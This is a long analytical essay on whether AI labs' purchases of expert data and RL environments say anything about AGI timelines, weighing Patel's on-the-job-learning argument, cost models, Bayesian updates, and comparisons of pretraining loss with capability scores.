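The essay is about people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and are also enthusiastic about the labs' spending on RL. By AGI, Patel means something like a system that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks the two positions conflict, for these reasons:

1. Labs pay a whole supply chain of companies to build particular skills into models before release, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel.
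2. People don't need this. They learn a program when a job calls for it, without having rehearsed every program they might ever use.
3. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, building the skills in beforehand is pointless.
4. If models will not soon learn on the job, AGI is not near, because most jobs depend on things that a worker learns only by doing them.

Models either will or will not learn on the job soon, so anyone who accepts both conditional statements must give up either the enthusiasm for RL or the short timeline, but the argument so far doesn't determine which. To reach a forecast, Patel adds a claim that uses the spending as evidence. He thinks the labs' purchases hint that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly and learning badly on the job. In December 2025 he expected AGI in a decade or two, and thought that on-the-job learning at a human level might take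 another five to ten years.

Patel sees the same problem in robotics. A person with very little training can do useful work by steering today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough for many jobs. Because no software learns that quickly, developers have to go into a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel's best-known example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one, and thought AI would struggle with such work. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher was right about the task but overlooked what the job requires. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's week contains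 many other small judgements like this one. Employers value people because they don't have to build a training process for each judgement.

Suppose a classifier needs 2,000 labelled images and a biologist spends 30 seconds on each. Labelling them would take almost 17 hours before any training starts, and the biologist might have to do it again if the stain changes. A new colleague might learn the same task in an afternoon.

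The comparison is less lopsided if a general model can learn the distinction from a few labelled slides in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar reply to an earlier essay by Patel. Patel had found that a model helping with an article became useful after several paragraphs of corrections, then lost everything it had learned when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggested starting each session with a set of good examples. Patel's essay had also compared written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting one student try once, then giving notes on the mistakes to the next beginner. Identifying macrophages may fall between helping with an article and playing the saxophone, because the biologist might struggle to describe the difference in words but could easily supply pictures.

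### The comparison with expert systems

Patel drew on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a post by Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. Millidge argues that much of what forecasters credit to better algorithms is due to better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the skills that developers test. He compares the two models to a child prepared since birth for one exam and a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The first would get the better mark even if both had the same aptitude.

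The post then compares buying expert data to building expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. Labs now pay specialists for examples of their reasoning and train a model to imitate them. Millidge thought the need for so much effort implied that the models still lacked the core ability to learn that an AGI must have. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and Millidge doubted that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

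Millidge moved only slightly towards a later date for AGI because of this. Millidge also warns that the post contains no detailed evidence and is in theory "just vibes".

The comparison with expert systems depends on how far training carries over to tasks outside the training data. An expert system could apply only the rules that engineers had given it. If a model trained on 500 company valuations can value a company unlike any of them, its developers need to write down fewer cases. Spending on the data doesn't show whether the model can do this. In September 2026, Millidge told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that RL already generalizes to some extent in practice. Millidge thought a lasting gap between simulated and real tasks was improbable, but named it as a likely explanation if AI had not transformed the world by 2036.

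### Training a skill once for everyone

The claim that on-the-job learning would make pre-built skills pointless ignores the number of customers. Let $C$ be what a lab pays to build a skill into a model, $n$ the number of customers who need the skill, and $c$ the cost to each of them of having the model learn it at work. Building it in is cheaper whenever

$$C<nc$$

Suppose the data and computing needed to train a model in spreadsheet modelling cost $10 million, and a model that learned well on the job could learn the skill at each firm for $500. Across 100,000 customer firms, learning on the job would cost $50 million. A lab with such a model would still save $40 million by buying the data.

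Patel anticipated this reply and accepted it for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he argued that people underestimate how many job skills are specific to the company and the context, and that models have no robust, efficient way to learn them. In the formula, $n$ is 1 for the way a single lab prepares its slides, so no saving is possible.

That answer defends the view that AGI requires learning on the job, but it makes the spending weaker evidence for that view. Most of what labs are known to have bought has a large $n$: copies of Slack and Gmail, company valuations, legal questions, medical rubrics. A lab would buy these whether or not its models could learn on the job. Patel's argument about context is based on observing what people do all day, so it would be just as strong if labs had bought nothing.

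Patel's essay also gives a reason to think that the context-specific part of some jobs is smaller than it looks. He expects diminishing returns as more future AI systems learn from their work. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If he is right, much of what consultants learn at one firm also applies at others, and a lab could collect it once and sell it to everyone.

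The contrast with human workers is also less sharp than Patel makes it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, which requires subsidies because residents cost more than they bring in. He accepts an estimate from the AI model Claude that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. Many professions rehearse their work at length before anyone relies on them, even if people may not rehearse every program they will use. Physicians' rubrics and simulated law firms are more like that kind of schooling than like a lesson in Excel.

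Models can learn on the job to varying degrees. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that models are worse than people at telling whether they have done something well, and that they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Patel also expects gradual progress. A lab whose models learned moderately well on the job would probably buy somewhat less data, but it would have no reason to stop buying it.

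### Why a lab would buy data it could do without

A purchase shows that a lab expected the extra data to be worth its price, but not how the model would have performed without it. If training on purchased tasks raised a model's pass rate on spreadsheet work from 85 to 92 percent, and the improvement brought in $50 million of business, a lab would pay $10 million for the tasks. An outsider who saw only the payment could not tell whether the model had started at 85 percent or at zero.

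Small improvements can be valuable because they compound over a long task. If a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step task rises from 98 to 99.5 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 67 to 90 percent. A customer might refuse to rely on the weaker model and pay well for the better one, even though both are clearly capable of the work.

Competition also creates demand. Millidge says "high quality" data means data close to the tasks developers care about, and adds that a cynic would say it means the tests. Mercor sets its prices partly by what a customer would pay to reach the top of a ranking. If one lab buys banking tasks and its scores rise, its rivals have a reason to buy them too, even if the scores exaggerate the benefit to bankers. Some of the material is used for testing rather than training, although requests for environments appear to be mostly for training.

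One reader of Patel's essay thought that OpenAI had hired former bankers to build a near-term product for rich customers, and that the project was little evidence of how OpenAI expected to reach AGI. The reader added that purchases across a much wider range of occupations would count against this explanation. Labs and their vendors have since recruited doctors, lawyers, marketers and recreation workers. A plan to serve a few wealthy industries can't explain all of this demand, though a plan to sell one general assistant to every industry could.

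Labs might be buying specific skills because they expect general ones to result. According to Patel's mid-2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, labs hope that practice on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model to work on an unfamiliar problem for weeks and recover from its own mistakes. The model could then learn what it needed within a session, if its context window (the amount of material it can take into account at once) could hold months of experience. It would not matter that training had been wildly inefficient, because the lab would pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

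This is close to the opposite of the belief that Patel had read into the purchases six months earlier. A lab must buy a set of tasks for each skill if it expects narrow practice to stay narrow, but it must also buy as many different tasks as it can if it expects such practice to produce a general learner. In either case, outsiders would see it ordering thousands of varied environments. Patel says it is an open empirical question whether the bet will succeed. His main hint that it may not is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to handle long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this, and the remark could be about the mechanics of processing long texts.

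The same essay suggests that what labs buy is more informative than how much they spend. Models improved slowly at using computers, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. Patel's explanation is that a model needs to try the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, and Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Labs therefore buy copies of websites. They would not need so many copies if models learned from a few attempts, so this spending is decent evidence that training is inefficient. It is weaker evidence about what pretraining left out, since a model might understand online shopping well and still need many attempts to become reliable at it. Patel doubts that anyone can build a similar practice environment for winning a court case or an election, where the result takes months to arrive and nobody can replay the events.

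### A pipeline in place of a learner

The automation of most jobs may not be far off, even if models never learn at work as people do. In an online discussion of Millidge's post, one reader proposed an opposite hypothesis. AI companies have built a pipeline that identifies valuable skills their models lack, collects data or builds environments for those skills, and adds them to the next big training run. The pipeline could keep running until it had automated most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so, and then take on new jobs as they appeared. The reader accepted that the result would be far less efficient than a human brain and might not deserve the name AGI.

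The commenter gave three reasons why the pipeline might speed up:

- Models already improve at some things they have not practised. Claude, for example, was getting better at the video game Pokémon without, as far as the commenter knew, having trained on it. With enough varied training, each new skill might need less data than the last, until a few examples were enough.
- AI is taking over parts of the pipeline, such as writing the code for environments. A company that found and filled gaps automatically would behave like a fast learner even if each of its models was a slow one. Models went from weak to strong at mathematics in about two years, much faster than a student does.
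- Faster AI research might soon produce a better way of learning.

The commenter wasn't sure which hypothesis was closer to the truth and gave the pipeline "substantial weight". The commenter wanted figures for the cost of giving every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding had received, how fast that cost would fall, and how much training on one skill helps with others.

The total cost depends heavily on these numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 5,000 tasks at $2,000 apiece. The total is $10 billion, which the industry could afford. If the amount of data needed falls by 20 percent each time the number of occupations covered doubles, the thousandth occupation needs only 11 percent as much as the first, and the total drops to about $1.6 billion. But suppose Patel is right about context, and each occupation also needs 50 extra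 tasks at each of 10,000 firms. Those 500 million extra tasks would cost $1 trillion. The industry could afford to buy tasks for a long list of occupations, but buying separate tasks for each workplace would be very expensive unless the models themselves could write them cheaply.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that training a model on every task in a job would be enough, because someone running a project also has to decide what the tasks are and notice when one has become unnecessary. Developers could try to train for this too, as Mercor intends to with its simulated co-workers and longer tasks, but the graders would be harder to write.

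People also disagree about how much higher-quality purchases would help. Some expected a jump in performance once labs replaced crude early environments with good ones. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that such a jump above the existing trend is unlikely. Even if this is right, the pipeline hypothesis could still hold, because it requires only steady improvement for long enough.

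### How far spending should move an estimate

Probabilities make it easier to see how much the purchases prove. Take two hypotheses about a field such as tax law. On the first, data from the field is essential, meaning that a model does the work badly without it, however good its general training. On the second, such data only sharpens a skill that the model would have anyway. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and thinks heavy spending 95 percent likely if the data is essential and 80 percent likely if it only sharpens. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the data is essential, given the spending, is

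$$\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.80\times 0.5}=0.54$$

The spending has raised the estimate by four percentage points. Reaching 90 percent would take 13 independent observations of this strength, but purchases by 13 labs would not be independent, because labs copy one another.

The result depends mostly on the 80 percent figure. Someone who thought labs would rarely buy data just to sharpen a skill might use 30 percent instead, and the same spending would then raise the estimate to 76 percent. But the savings from training once, the value of reliability and pressure from rivals are all reasons to set the figure high.

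The amount of data needed to bring a model to a fixed standard in each new field could be better evidence, because the two hypotheses make different predictions about it. It would also test the weak form of pretraining sufficiency. If the data only sharpens what is already in the model, this amount should fall over time. If the data is essential, the amount could still fall, because models might get faster at learning from expert material, but that is less likely. Suppose the chance of a fall is 70 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

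| Observation | Chance if data is essential | Chance if data only sharpens | Updated probability that data is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Heavy spending, then data needs per field fall | 20% | 70% | 25% |
| Heavy spending, then data needs per field do not fall | 80% | 30% | 76% |

The chances in the last two rows are for the second observation, and the update starts from 54 percent. Either result would move the estimate by more than 20 points.

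Total spending doesn't measure how much purchased data models need in each field. It depends on the number of fields, the amount of data per field and the price, so it can rise while the need in each field falls. Labs also raise their standards as models improve. Repeated purchases of easy material in a field that a lab had covered for years would be stronger evidence of a continuing need. Edwin Chen's statement that models need steady training even on basic problems is evidence of this kind, but his company, Surge AI, sells that training.

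In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasts and risks, wanted to know how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulated environments, carries over to messier real tasks such as booking flights. She thought the answer could help decide between her own view and the view that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI. It also bears on Patel's argument, because good transfer would make the labs' bet on thousands of environments look sound.

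### Patel's change of forecast

In December 2025, Patel also considered the reply that labs might be using clumsy RL to build an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it would then work out how to learn efficiently from experience. He found this "super implausible", because the researcher would have to solve a problem that had defeated people for decades while lacking the learning abilities of a child. He added that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, and he took the labs' purchases as a sign that they had something else in mind. However, a lab may have both aims at once, since selling a model that makes slides can help pay for research.

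By November 2026, Patel had come to accept the reply he had dismissed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

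Much of what changed Patel's mind came from mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from high-school competitions, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in the subject, in 88 hours. Critics such as Toby Ord pointed out that AI had shown little ability to ask profound new questions. Patel replied that the model had solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research requires it even less than mathematics does, because a lab can find out which recipe trains a better model by trying many and measuring the results.

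He also cites evidence from inside the labs. METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026.

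Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that current models lack the basic capabilities needed to learn on the job, and that this limits their usefulness. He says they remain worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now believes that narrow excellence at AI research will lead to general ability. If automated researchers can make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, he argues, the systems at the end of that year could learn as people do.

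This removes the link between Patel's description of current models and his forecast. Human-level AI can be near even if a current model learns poorly at work, as long as the model is good enough at research to help build its successor. Sales of expert data grew quickly in 2026 as Patel's forecast became shorter. Such purchases had seemed to him a sign of slow progress, but they turned out to be compatible with very fast progress.

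The new forecast still depends on research on measurable problems leading to learning on problems that are hard to measure. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague aims into data and environments that a model can't game. Patel answered that there are good measures of general ability, including pretraining loss and how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He also said that methods spread from one problem to others, as the transformer did from translation to text and images. A study he did with the student Jerry Han suggested to him that machine-learning researchers can improve pretraining data without expertise in other fields.

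Fast learning of an unfamiliar game would be real evidence of the missing ability, though a game gives quicker and clearer feedback than most jobs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, gave a reason for caution in the September discussion with Patel. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, and then its weaker judgement elsewhere becomes the bottleneck. A researcher does not become 100 times as productive by using a model that writes far more code than a person.

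If automated research produces a system that learns well at work, Patel's original argument implies that labs would have little reason to commission tasks for rare or local skills, such as reading one laboratory's slides. They might still buy material for skills that millions of customers share, because teaching those once would still be cheaper.

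## Pretraining loss compared with capability

Spending is indirect evidence about what pretraining supplies. A more direct test compares models with the same pretraining loss, meaning that their base models predict text equally well. If one is much more capable, the difference came from something after pretraining, unless the base models differed in a way the loss doesn't measure. Outsiders could rarely apply this test to the leading models because labs kept their losses secret. Then, in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a series of losses within two weeks of each other.

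### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI published its figures first, on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) states that the losses are calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.904 therefore means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 40 percent.

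GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot model, has that loss. o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, has a loss of 0.902. But on a scale of general capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Those scores first appeared on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), whose title means "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, exposing three very strong internal models".

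| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different data, so Claude and GPT losses aren't comparable. The capability scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one number. They may differ slightly from Epoch AI's public scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives 127 and 149 simply as capability scores, without mentioning that they come from Anthropic's internal version.

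The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimates for the best models, 16.6 points a year. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points more. At that rate, as a rough estimate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would explain less than one point of the gap. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below o3 despite its lower loss.

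The pair is close to a controlled comparison because, according to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model. They wrote in January 2026 that post-training and more RL compute had produced all the gains in OpenAI's flagship models for 18 months. o3's slightly lower loss might come from mid-training, which OpenAI uses to update a model's knowledge.

Later training added the 22 points to this particular base model. The same RL might have achieved very little on a much weaker one, since a model learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds at it. The gain therefore doesn't show that post-training accounts for some fixed share of o3's ability.

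### Pachocki's argument and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki argues for tracking loss because he thinks AI's intelligence comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. In his view, the many techniques in a modern AI system that target particular capabilities are mostly "harnessing" that intelligence. A predictor is also a compressor. If a model gives a token the probability $p$, an ideal code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token. To compress text better, a model has to find more of the regularities in it.

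Pachocki's evidence is that new abilities appeared as the loss fell. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

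The mathematical breakthroughs are decent evidence that a better base model matters. OpenAI had been doing large-scale RL since o1, but the breakthroughs came only after pretraining loss had dropped well below GPT-4o's. However, RL also improved over the same period, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how the model with a pretraining loss of 0.76 would have done with the RL of 2024.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to Pachocki's proposal to use it as a limit on development, because loss does not depend on RL at all. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable of the two. Similarly, Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models in the table, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had practically identical losses, but their scores rose by 10.5 points.

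According to Pachocki's post, part of the explanation is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not lower the loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of someone else's code, so it does not reflect whether the model has learned to check its own work over thousands of tokens.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse without harming the final product, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. This matters for the test as well as for regulation, because two base models with different losses may be equally good starting points for RL. Results from two recent Anthropic models suggest that a lower loss doesn't always come with a higher score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and scores 177.4, while an unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower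 loss, 0.238, and a lower score, 175.8.

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 refutes only the idea that loss alone determines capability. The 22 points fit two other views equally well. One is the middle form of pretraining sufficiency, in which RL drew out what was already in GPT-4o's base model. The other is that RL taught o3 new skills.

### Whether pretraining had stalled

One explanation for the boom in expert data is that pretraining stopped working and labs had to find other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's pretraining losses up to late 2025 fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

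The early part of that flat stretch is less certain than the rest. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If one model's tokenizer splits a passage into 25 tokens and another's splits it into 20, and both models predict the whole passage equally well, the second model will have a loss per token 25 percent higher. The change of tokenizer could therefore hide a real improvement. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't have this problem if they share a base model.

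In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. With 13 models in the published series, the ratio ranges from 4 to 10 depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll on METR's work. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

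Mercor took in more money in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If labs had bought expert data only because pretraining had stalled, their purchases should have slowed once it recovered. Orders placed before the recovery could explain some of the increase, but contracts usually last only months. A better base model may even make expert data more useful to buy, because the model will sometimes succeed at harder tasks and can then learn from them.

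Anthropic's record is also evidence against a general stall. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, stayed there until early 2025, and reached 0.250 by April 2026. The report of Anthropic's $1 billion plan for RL environments came midway through that last decline. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google all made significant gains by scaling up pretraining while OpenAI relied on its old base model.

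In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not insist on this explanation but treats it as the default. If it is right, difficulties with pretraining could have pushed OpenAI towards post-training in 2024 and 2025. But these would be one company's engineering problems, not evidence that models had nothing more to learn from general text.

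### Capability sped up at a different time

Capability scores did not track pretraining loss. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. When the loss dropped steeply in 2026, METR found no corresponding change in the trend of the ECI or of its own capability index.

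nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, breaks the ECI trend down by company. The speed-up in 2024 happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing like it until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both, and simply reached Anthropic later. The other common explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI agents were speeding up its research. They can't explain OpenAI's, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

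On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis about the mismatch, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way at first and mainly through better base models later, while their overall capability rose steadily. This would explain why o3 beats GPT-4.5. It also means that a steady ECI trend can hide large changes in the source of progress.

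### Estimating the gain at a fixed loss

Pairs such as GPT-4o and o3 are striking partly because people chose them for that reason. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, instead used every open-weight reasoning model whose base model and ECI score were available, except one that was too big for his machine. This gave him 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so outsiders can measure its loss directly.

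He measured each base model on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all of it newer than anything the models had trained on, and adjusted for their different tokenizers. Then he fitted

$$\text{ECI}=a+bL+ct$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $c$ is the number of points that models gain per year when the loss stays the same. It came to 6.9, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, and dividing one by the other gives 52 percent, with an interval of 35 to 75. So if two open models had equally good base models and one came out 18 months later, the later one should score about 10 points higher. The frontier would have moved by 20.

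The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the result was about the same whichever kind of text Ivanov used. This consistency eases the worry that losses on code in OpenAI's chart might fall just because newer models train on more code.

But the release date is a proxy for everything other than the loss that changed over 18 months. If newer base models are better prepared for RL in ways that the loss doesn't measure, the formula attributes that improvement to the date. The 52 percent is also not quite a share of progress, because the numerator describes a typical model in the sample and the denominator describes only the best ones.

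Ivanov says it is "far from given" that the figure applies to closed models, and there are reasons to expect a higher one for them. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that Alibaba was using only about 5 percent as much computing to post-train its open Qwen models as to pretrain them, and that most Chinese labs were at an early stage of scaling RL. The known examples of closed models improved faster. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came in the 11 months between their releases, a rate of about 24 points a year, and the three Claude Sonnet models gained about 16 points a year.

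Those rates probably overstate the normal pace, because both include the move from ordinary chatbots to models that reason at length. All 19 of Ivanov's models came after that change. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 could also mean that pretraining now contributes a larger share of closed models' progress than it did in 2025. For now, around half is a reasonable estimate of pretraining's share for open models, but little more than a guess for closed ones.

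Some open-weight models were also trained with purchased expertise. Kourabi and Patel think Surge sells to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that RL environments played a huge part in improving those labs' models.

### Better data without experts

Progress within pretraining may also depend heavily on data, as Millidge argued without detailed evidence. Patel and Han (2026) quantified this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare the models by loss because the training data varied.

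Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they would make training about 44 times as efficient.

The improvement in public pretraining corpora between 2019 and 2025 is not evidence that labs need expert data. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public corpora drew on scrapes of the whole internet, with better text extraction and more sophisticated filters, including classifiers trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many such improvements look like ones that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing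 the results. That kind of test does not require experts such as physicians or bankers. Patel and Han did not investigate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another.

The effect may not be the same size for large models. The biggest training runs in the study used $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, a ten-millionth of the $10^{26}$ at which some American state laws start to classify a model as a frontier model. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter more for small models, which have little room for useless information. A large model can absorb a lot of poor text, and filtering too hard would mean training it on the same pages many times. They also think their efficiency figure understates the benefit of better model designs, which has mainly been to make very large training runs possible.

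### Changes that came together

Pretraining loss can roughly separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training, but later training includes much more than purchased expertise. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI greatly expanded RL on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and taught the model to reason for much longer. Developers may also use distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Any of these could raise a score without changing the pretraining loss. OpenAI's project with former bankers became public only in October 2025, six months after o3's release, and may not have contributed to the 22-point difference.

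Epoch AI has the same difficulty explaining the acceleration of 2024, because more inference compute, heavier RL and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months. One of the four measures it examined, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that RL had not concentrated on conditions like these. If so, part of the gain on the other measures depended on what labs chose to train for, but they could have used free coding problems as easily as tasks bought from professionals.

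The line between pretraining and later training is blurred. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI feeds data from its post-training programmes back into mid-training. Mid-training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, so if a lab measures loss after that stage, material that experts helped to create could lower the loss and be counted as a success for pretraining. To isolate what the experts added, a lab would have to train copies of one base model with and without the expert material, keep everything else the same, and compare the results.

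## Training experiments on what expert data adds

Two projects from 2023 suggested that specialist training mattered less than many developers had assumed. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took about three quarters of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 percent of 300 test prompts, and tended to prefer them to those of a copy of the Meta model trained on 52,000 examples. *BloombergGPT* (2023) took the opposite approach and trained a 50-billion-parameter model on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The model beat earlier ones on financial tasks. But on ConvFinQA, a set of financial questions, it got 43 percent right, while GPT-4 got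 69 to 76 percent with no examples in its prompt, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025).

The LIMA and BloombergGPT results both favour pretraining, but neither is a good test of the data labs buy now. LIMA's prompts were mostly everyday requests, and its judges were not professionals. BloombergGPT was trained on financial documents rather than bankers' worked answers or rubrics, and it differed from GPT-4 in much more than its data. Later experiments have shown that RL can do far more than set the format of a model's answers, though researchers still disagree about whether it adds ability. In medicine and office work, a few thousand graded tasks have produced large gains, and model-written tasks or rubrics have often worked nearly as well as expert-written ones.

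### The pass@k test

Researchers test the middle form of pretraining sufficiency, in which post-training only draws out existing ability, by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If RL only makes good answers more frequent, the base model should catch up once it has enough attempts. To estimate pass@k, a researcher draws $n$ attempts, counts the $c$ successes and computes

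$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 10 attempts and 2 successes, there are 120 ways to choose 3 attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@3 is therefore 1 - 56/120, or 0.53.

The ranking of two models can change as $k$, the number of attempts per problem, grows. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 10 percent of attempts and a harder one in 2 percent. After RL, it might solve the easier problem in 90 percent of attempts and never solve the harder one. With one attempt per problem, the average chance of solving a problem is 45 percent for the RL version and 6 percent for the base model. With 128 attempts, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 50 percent for the RL version and 96 percent for the base model.

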